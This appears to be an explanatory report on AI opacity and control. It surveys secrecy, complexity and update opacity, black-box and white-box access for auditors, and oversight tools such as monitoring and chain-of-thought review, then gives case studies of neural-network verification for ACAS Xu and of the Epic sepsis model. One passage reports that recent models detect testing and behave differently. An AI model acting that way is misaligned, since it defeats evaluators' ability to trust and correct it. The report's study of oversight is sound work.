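# Why AI Systems Are Hard to Understand and Control in Practice

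## What opacity and control mean for a deployed AI system

An AI system is opaque when the people who need to know why it produced an output cannot find out. A court may be barred from seeing a vendor's formula, a clerk may be unable to read code, or an engineer may see every number in a neural network and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another. Control is about whether anyone can limit the system, stop it, or answer for what it did. Both problems particularly concern the developers who train AI models and the deployers who use them in a product or an organisation.

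### How training produces behaviour

Older software follows rules that somebody wrote down. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benefits program that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule may be unfair, since it can exclude women on maternity leave, but an official can find it in the code, read it and change it. Thousands of interacting rules, however, can become too much for any person to follow.

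A neural network is a long calculation that passes an input through layers of simple units. Its output is determined by the strengths of the connections between those units, called weights, and no single line of code is responsible for it. The numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output are called activations.

Take a language model, a network that developers train to continue text. The training program feeds it a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next token (a short word or part of one). A formula then turns the probability $p$ of the token that really came next into a penalty, usually $L = -\log p$. At $p = 0.9$ the penalty is about 0.1; at $p = 0.01$ it is about 4.6. For each weight $w$, the program works out how the penalty would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

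$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February 2026, this first phase runs over billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model with further examples and with rewards, either for outputs that people prefer or for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. In every phase, people choose the data and the scoring, and the training procedure sets the weights. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up with, so a developer who knows exactly how a model was trained can still know very little about why it gives a particular answer.

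A large AI model has too many weights for a person to read. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reached a trillion weights, and reading that many at one per second would take about 31,700 years. The reader would still learn little, because a single weight has no meaning on its own, and its effect depends on the other weights and on the input.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity and change

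In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. Each needs a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. COMPAS is a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it, with written warnings, although the court could not verify the vendor's secret method. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if the vendor disclosed how it works.

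Publishing a program's code does not give people the expertise to understand it. If the benefits office published its full program, most claimants still couldn't read it, though a programmer at an advice centre could explain it to them in an afternoon.

An AI system can be too complex for even its programmers to understand. For example, a spam filter that has learned from millions of messages might put a plumber's invoice in the junk folder. An engineer with full access to the filter would find thousands of small numerical contributions from the wording, sender and layout, but no single one that a person would recognise as a reason.

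*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that people could understand but in practice don't, for lack of time or skill, from systems that no human is in a position to understand at all. It places virtually every system that learns from large datasets in both groups. Placing them in the second group needs some care, because one reason given is that the underlying mathematics may not be known yet, and research could change that. Rost raises a different concern. Recent models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even full access to their weights and training logs does not settle how they will behave in use. Rost hypothesizes that disclosure works for simple tools and fails for the most capable systems. The evidence is one analyst's ratings of six cases, and the cases with the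 most capable AI include the weakest institutions, so it is hard to tell whether disclosure fails because the AI is more capable or because the institutions are weaker.

Burrell's three sources of opacity describe a system at one moment, but deployed systems also change, which creates a fourth obstacle. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity. In the paper's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic tool and gets a diagnosis. After the tool is updated, the doctor enters the details of a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and the tool returns a different diagnosis. The doctor can't just trust the newer version, because training on new data sometimes lowers accuracy, overall or for the worst-served group of patients. Without updates, though, the tool becomes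 outdated as hospitals' record software and patients change.

Users also lose what they had learned about a tool when it is updated. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a system, and the joint performance of person and machine fell sharply until people relearned it. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) trace the problem to records of changes, which may not exist, may sit in documents that a clinician can't reach in time, or may be too technical to use. They propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how far to rely on the output, because announcing every change would overwhelm them with notices. They illustrate this framework with a medical example, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a ward. Wood and Rebera note that outside reviewers have a related problem, because if a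 developer retrains a system every few weeks, the version under review may be replaced before the review ends.

### Four things people mean by understanding

Suppose an airline deploys an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) to answer customers and issue refunds. The agent refunds £900 to a customer with a non-refundable ticket. People across the airline now want to understand the system, but they want to know different things about it.

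The finance director wants to predict how many wrong refunds the agent will issue next month. Running the agent on old requests gives an estimate, but doesn't show why it makes mistakes. Another customer, whose request failed, wants an explanation of that one decision. The engineer wants to find the cause of the wrong payment, meaning something that would have prevented it had it been different, such as an outdated policy document or an ambiguous instruction. The insurer wants a guarantee that a payment like this will never happen again.

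Succeeding at one of these tasks may not help with the others. Suppose the airline runs 10,000 test requests and sees no wrong refund. By the usual statistical rule (after $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$), the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 100,000 requests a month, that could mean 30 wrong payments, or more if real customers write differently from the test ones. The airline can guarantee that no refund exceeds £500 without understanding the model at all, by adding one line of ordinary code to the payment software. But many things people want to rule out, such as misleading a customer, can't be written as a line of code.

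Researchers who study the insides of models draw similar distinctions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) separates three tasks: diagnosing known failures, examining the reasoning behind a decision, which may be faulty even when the output looks right, and anticipating failures that nobody has seen. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because describing, predicting and intervening are different questions that need different evidence. Some explanations are still better than others. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, while an unfaithful one is only plausible, and people can tell them apart only by testing a claim that could turn out false. If the engineer blames the policy document, for example, she can test that explanation by replacing the document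 and running the request again.

### Control before, during and after use

Setting limits beforehand works best on narrow machines. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which operate too quickly for anyone to supervise. Engineers can specify the relevant conditions and build the limits in because they know the system and get enough feedback from it. Manheim and Homewood think such limits are impossible to design with present methods where the context shifts or the range of possible actions is open.

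Stopping or correcting a system during use requires a person who notices the problem in time and has the means to act. Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, imagine image-recognition software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If its alert goes to a security officer, the officer looks at the footage and nothing further happens. If the same software steers an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, there may be no one who can stop it. Speed can also prevent intervention, as in high-frequency trading, where no human can react fast enough. Adding a person does not always help. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose whole job is to approve a computed decision may supply only a "veneer of human oversight".

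Assigning responsibility afterwards raises a different difficulty because many parties were involved. Rystrøm and colleagues name three candidates in government: the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. Manheim and Homewood class appeals, liability and accident reports as oversight, and reserve the word "control" for action before or during use. The distinction is reasonable, since recovering £900 on Friday doesn't prevent Monday's payment. But people who demand control over AI usually also want someone to be held responsible for the damage, and the prospect of paying for it affects what companies deploy.

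### The parts of a deployed system

The airline's agent is also a system that includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. Such a system may have filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

| Part | What it does | Who can usually see it |
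|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns text into answers and tool commands | The developer; anyone, if the model is open-weight |
| Instructions | Standing text that accompanies every conversation, such as the refund policy | The airline, except for any text that the developer adds |
| Data | Bookings, documents and earlier messages that the model receives | The airline; only the developer sees the training data |
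| Tools | Make payments, change bookings, send email | The airline, if it keeps logs |
| Model router | Picks which of several models answers a request | Whoever operates it, which may be neither the airline nor the developer |
| Hosting company | Runs the model on its computers | The host; the airline sees the service and the bill |
| Human user | Writes the request and acts on the answer | The airline sees the messages, but not what the customer does next |

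The cause of the £900 refund could be in almost any of these rows. The airline's engineer can check the instructions, the documents and the payment log herself. But she may not learn whether the developer changed the model on Sunday night, or whether the router sent the request to a cheaper one, unless another company tells her. The public can see even less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

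### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. White-box access also shows the weights and activations, and commonly allows the tester to retrain a copy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places grey-box access between the two, with a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each token. The difference matters most when a test finds nothing. A black-box tester who collects a hundred refusals knows only that those hundred prompts failed, while a tester who can retrain a copy can check whether the model still has the dangerous ability despite refusing.

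Most outside testers have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and they are often short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest matching access to the stakes, with black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, and white-box access and comprehensive information when the release decision depends on the result. Companies have reasons to hesitate, since token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and supervising visitors takes staff time. To address these concerns, the paper proposes controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, which auditors in other industries already use. These measures would deal with secrecy but not complexity, because testers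 given a trillion weights would still have to make sense of them.

### Whether understanding is keeping up, and the tools for oversight

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in an editorial in *Science* that AI tools are advancing faster than people's understanding of how they work, while the tools get better at modelling people, including their fears and their need to belong. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* also reports their concern that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and describes a "narrowing window" for understanding them. The editorial is an expert judgement, and there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. The concern about AI-designed AI is still easy to follow, because people make fewer of the design choices.

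The people responsible for these systems have the following main tools.

- Formal proof establishes mathematically that a system stays within stated limits for every input in a defined range.
- Evaluations measure behaviour on chosen inputs, usually before release.
- Red-teaming sets people or programs to provoke failures on purpose.
- Interpretability research looks for the causes of an output in the weights and activations.
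- Chain-of-thought review searches a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.
- Monitoring measures behaviour after a system has gone into use and can alert a person to anything unusual.
- Permissions restrict what an agent can reach, and logs record what it did.
- Human review gives a person the power to change or reverse an output.
- Incident reports collect failures and near misses so that other organisations can learn from them.
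- Audits check a system or a company against stated claims or standards.
- Legal rights to an explanation, an appeal or compensation let the people affected contest a decision.

Each of the nine cases that follow isolates a different obstacle, as far as real deployments allow. The first is a neural network for aircraft that is small enough to check by proof. The others involve a vendor's secrecy, a legal duty to explain, a system's size, written reasoning that may not be faithful, pressure to cut costs, doubt about which model is running, more actions than people can review, and limits on what outsiders may inspect. The cases were chosen for contrast, so they can't show how common each obstacle is.

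## ACAS Xu: an aircraft system small enough to check by proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the position and speed of another aircraft and gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. Researchers built an experimental version from neural networks and proved that, across whole ranges of situations, the networks never give certain kinds of bad advice.

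### From a table to 45 networks

The original ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table and contains no neural network. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the system's designers built the table by modelling encounters between aircraft mathematically and having a computer score every piece of advice in every situation. Seven numbers describe each situation: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft come too close in height, and the previous advice. The table covers 120 million combinations, with five scores for each. After the designers cut it to a 180th of its original size, it still took up more than 2 gigabytes.

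The table of scores is too large for the computers in certified aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 megabytes. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes but needed fifty times as long as the table to compute an answer. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to vertical conflict and five values of the previous advice. Only one network runs at a time, so the set is about as fast as the table.

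In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks led to about 185 near-collisions per million encounters, compared with 147 for the table. After the researchers changed the training, the rate fell to 145, too close to the table's to count as a clear improvement over it. The retrained networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried the table-based version of ACAS Xu in a successful flight test in 2014, two years before researchers published a network version. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls the 45 networks an "early prototype", and Julian and colleagues noted that nobody had yet used neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics. The networks have since become a standard test case. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which explores a way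 to shrink the table without a neural network, calls them the most widely used reference version in the literature.

### Turning a safety rule into a search

Simulations test a finite number of situations, and a network could still give bad advice in an untested situation between two of them. Katz and colleagues therefore checked whole ranges of inputs at once.

One of the properties concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It covers every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In all of these situations, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The networks give the best advice the lowest score, so the property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest of the five output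 scores.

A program then searches those ranges for an exception, which is an input that makes "clear of conflict" score lowest. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for every input in those ranges.

The search depends on the simplicity of the network's units. Each of the 45 networks has 300 of them, called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it passes $z$ along unchanged when $z$ is positive (the unit is on) and outputs zero when $z$ is negative (the unit is off). Fixing which units are on and which are off reduces the whole network to linear equations and inequalities. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems, can then check whether they have a solution.

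### A network with two units

A very small network, similar to the one Katz and colleagues use to explain their method, shows where the difficulty comes from. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two units, and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The quick way to check is to work out a range for each unit separately. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This check is inconclusive because the range extends above 1.5. The range is too wide because $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x = 1$ and $h_2$ reaches 1 only when $x = -1$, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

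The exact way is to go through every combination of on and off.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Inputs for which this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $y = x$, at most 1 |
| Off | On | $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $y = -x$, at most 1 |
| On | On | Only $x = 0$ | $y = 0$ |
| Off | Off | Only $x = 0$ | $y = 0$ |

The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.8, the first row would give a counterexample, such as $x = 0.9$.

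Two units give four cases, and each further unit can double the number. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. But rough bounds can eliminate most of them. If $x$ only ranges from 0.2 to 1, for example, then $h_1$ is always on and $h_2$ is always off, which leaves a single case.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, whose name combines ReLU and simplex, delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. It represents each unit's input and output as separate variables, which can be temporarily inconsistent. It adjusts the variables until they fit the required ranges, then repairs the units whose outputs don't match their inputs, tightening the bounds as it goes. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting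 on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

They tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45.

| Property | Networks | Result | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear" score stays under a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situations: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
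| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away but slower than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
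| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a narrower range: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Checking Property 8 exposed a real fault. The property covers cases where the drone has been turning gently left, the intruder is behind it on a similar heading, and the two aircraft are 100 seconds away from any vertical conflict. The network should then continue the gentle turn or declare the conflict over, but for at least one such input it advised something else, contrary to the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

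The 35 failures of property 2, by contrast, came from a mistake in the property, which ruled out behaviour that nobody needed to prevent. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable.

These proofs could be wrong, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers and its checks to keep the rounding errors small don't guarantee a correct result. The properties also describe only the network's advice at a single moment. Proving that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision would require a model of how both aircraft move, and the sensors would have to be right as well.

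### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means running the network on a proposed counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The proof starts from a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Katz and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a network. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test one condition:

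$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all $n$ conditions, and the sum reaches $n$ only if every condition holds. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do.

Researchers often went further and assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, as Lance Fortnow discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). According to Scott Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, which is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial. The result doesn't speed up existing verifiers, but it removes the usual argument that their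 worst case has to be exponential. A worst-case result is little help in predicting how long a particular network will take to verify.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Every tool runs on hardware of equal cost, and the teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The leading tools in 2025 and 2026 combined bounds with case splitting. They track how each unit depends on the input, which makes their bounds tighter than those in the two-unit example, and they use graphics processors to compute many cases at once.

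Verification of ACAS Xu has improved greatly, partly because of better hardware. The 2026 competition included 186 checks, covering the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The settled checks included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. One of the three tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 checks.

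Tools can also prove properties of much larger networks if the properties are narrow enough. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But each proof shows only that slight changes to one photograph's pixels won't change its label. It doesn't apply to other photographs, whereas property 3 of ACAS Xu covers a whole class of encounters.

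The type of network also matters. Language models use transformers, which involve more complicated operations than switching units on and off. The competition's image-recognising transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that score is hard to interpret because the test's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always returned "safe" would have scored the same.

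Verifiers are software and can contain bugs. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, they judged 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN to be wrong or to lack a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such answers, even though two researchers had created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs of such claims.

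### What aviation regulators ask for

In November 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal prepares the industry for AI systems that assist people and systems that work together with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation.

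In a discussion paper on its approach, EASA says a developer should show that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, the conditions it is designed for. The evidence includes defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring, and control over which version is in use. EASA also wants controls on how developers collect, select and label training data.

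Formal proof can supply some of this evidence. A declared domain resembles the input ranges in an ACAS Xu property, and a verifier can cover all of it. Collins Aerospace, which worked with EASA on a 2023 report about formal methods, contributed a VNN-COMP test of networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 properties in the test. But a proof about a network's weights can't show that the training data were representative or that the aircraft will stay within the declared domain.

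### Why the method does not carry over to language models

The first reason is size. The best verifier still fails on many properties of small transformers, and the largest open-weight language models have more than ten million times as many weights as those transformers. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of runs in a row.

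*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out a further difficulty, which is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of ten tokens. A tester with only black-box access might have to try every one to rule out a failure. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid this by treating many inputs together, as Reluplex did with distances and angles. But texts are harder to group, because adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas two distances a foot apart usually call for the same advice. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure that a formal rule can describe.

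The second reason is that nobody has a formal statement of what a good answer from a chatbot is, and faster computers wouldn't supply one. ACAS Xu had such a statement in its lookup table, which gives the preferred advice in 120 million situations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid design that uses the table to check the network. It divides the possible inputs into boxes along the table's grid, and a verifier checks in each box whether the network's possible advice agrees with the table's. The system can then use the network where the two agree and the table everywhere else.

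One of the VNN-COMP tests shows how researchers try to get around this. A language model first converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights then classifies it, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. To state a property, the researchers generate variations of a sentence, convert them all, and take the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier checks whether the small network classifies every point in the box the same way. Two tools settled all 1,080 checks in 2026, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs do not cover the language model. A counterexample may also be a point that matches no real sentence, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

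## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital tool that outsiders had to test for themselves

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Treatment works best early, when sepsis is hardest to tell apart from other illnesses. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes health-record software, offers hospitals a score meant to warn clinicians early. Researchers could check the ACAS Xu networks against written rules and a table of preferred advice, but a sepsis score has to be compared with what happened to real patients, because nobody can write down in advance which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's score before researchers published a large independent comparison.

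### How the score spread

The first version of the model is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of statistical model. In its standard form, it multiplies each item from the patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 100:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Each $x$ is an item from the record, such as an order for antibiotics, and each $b$ is a weight. "Penalised" means that training discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its data. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

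The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. At one hospital that Amy Carpenter Aquino described in 2019, a score of 6 in the emergency department or 8 on a ward brought up a warning on the clinician's screen.

Hospitals had little reason not to turn the model on. Epic does not charge for it, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used the company's software. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other upgrades. Epic responded that the programme is voluntary and that, although it requires an early-warning model for sepsis, hospitals may use another vendor's or build their own (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*).

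Epic and outside researchers disagreed about how secret the model was. Researchers at the University of Michigan complained about "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website. Both accounts can be true, since customers could read documents that patients and most outside researchers could not. A statistician can follow a formula like this one, but a hospital can't work out from the weights alone how often the score will be right about its own patients.

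### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The team counted a stay as sepsis if it met the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours of one another, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

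The main result was an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. MedCity News (2021) described the result as "classifying patients correctly 63% of the time", but that percentage would depend on the score at which a hospital sets its alarm, while AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

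At Michigan, the model triggered an alert when a patient's score reached 6. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in 60% of the cases it missed.

The team also found that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated in time. These patients made up 7% of all the sepsis cases, but some reports wrongly said 7% of the cases that clinicians missed. The published counts suggest that the model flagged a larger share of those. If patients in 40% of the 1,709 cases the model missed also did not get antibiotics in time, clinicians were late in roughly 870 cases, and the model flagged about a fifth of them.

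### Why most of the alerts were false

The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, so clinicians would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients at every alert, they would have to make 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis within the next four hours.

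The model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and stayed silent for 83% of the other stays (its specificity). A false-alarm rate of 17% may not sound disastrous, but it applies to 35,903 stays, while the 33% applies to only 2,552. In general, if a share $p$ of patients has the condition, the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

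A much better tool would still have this problem. Suppose a tool flags 90% of patients who develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't. At Michigan's sepsis rate, about 39% of its alerts would be correct. On a ward where only 1% of patients develop sepsis, about 8% of the same tool's alerts would be correct.

The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions. The model was right in about 80% of stays, counting those where it raised no alert, but a tool that never raised an alert would have been right in 93%.

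### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the analysis left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to miss few cases, and that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic's own results support the point about false alarms. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) cites a company report in which 16% of alerts were true at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40.

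But Michigan's threshold was within the 5-to-8 range that Epic suggested, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that Michigan's missed, and changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC.

Epic also pointed to better results elsewhere, especially at Prisma Health in South Carolina. It cited a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality there in one statement and a 22% reduction in another. Mortality is a more important measure than AUC, and a mediocre alarm could still save lives if staff respond to it well. But the Prisma study compared patients before and after the alerts went live, so other changes in care may explain some of the difference.

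In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy to two choices in its development, rather than to calculation errors. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. As a result, the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when they would recognise them.

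### Did the score echo what clinicians already suspected?

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and the model's score rises at 2:15 p.m. At 4 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 4 p.m. will credit the model with an early warning, although the doctor had already ordered treatment when the score rose.

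Kamran and colleagues tested for this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The strictest version used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

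| Scores that count | AUC | Alerts that were true | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model can look excellent or useless on the same patients, depending on which scores an evaluation includes. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. For those patients, the model did no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

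Copying is only part of the explanation, because predicting earlier is also harder. At the time of the first order, a typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, the harder task could account for more than half of the Epic model's drop, and the model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour for much of the rest.

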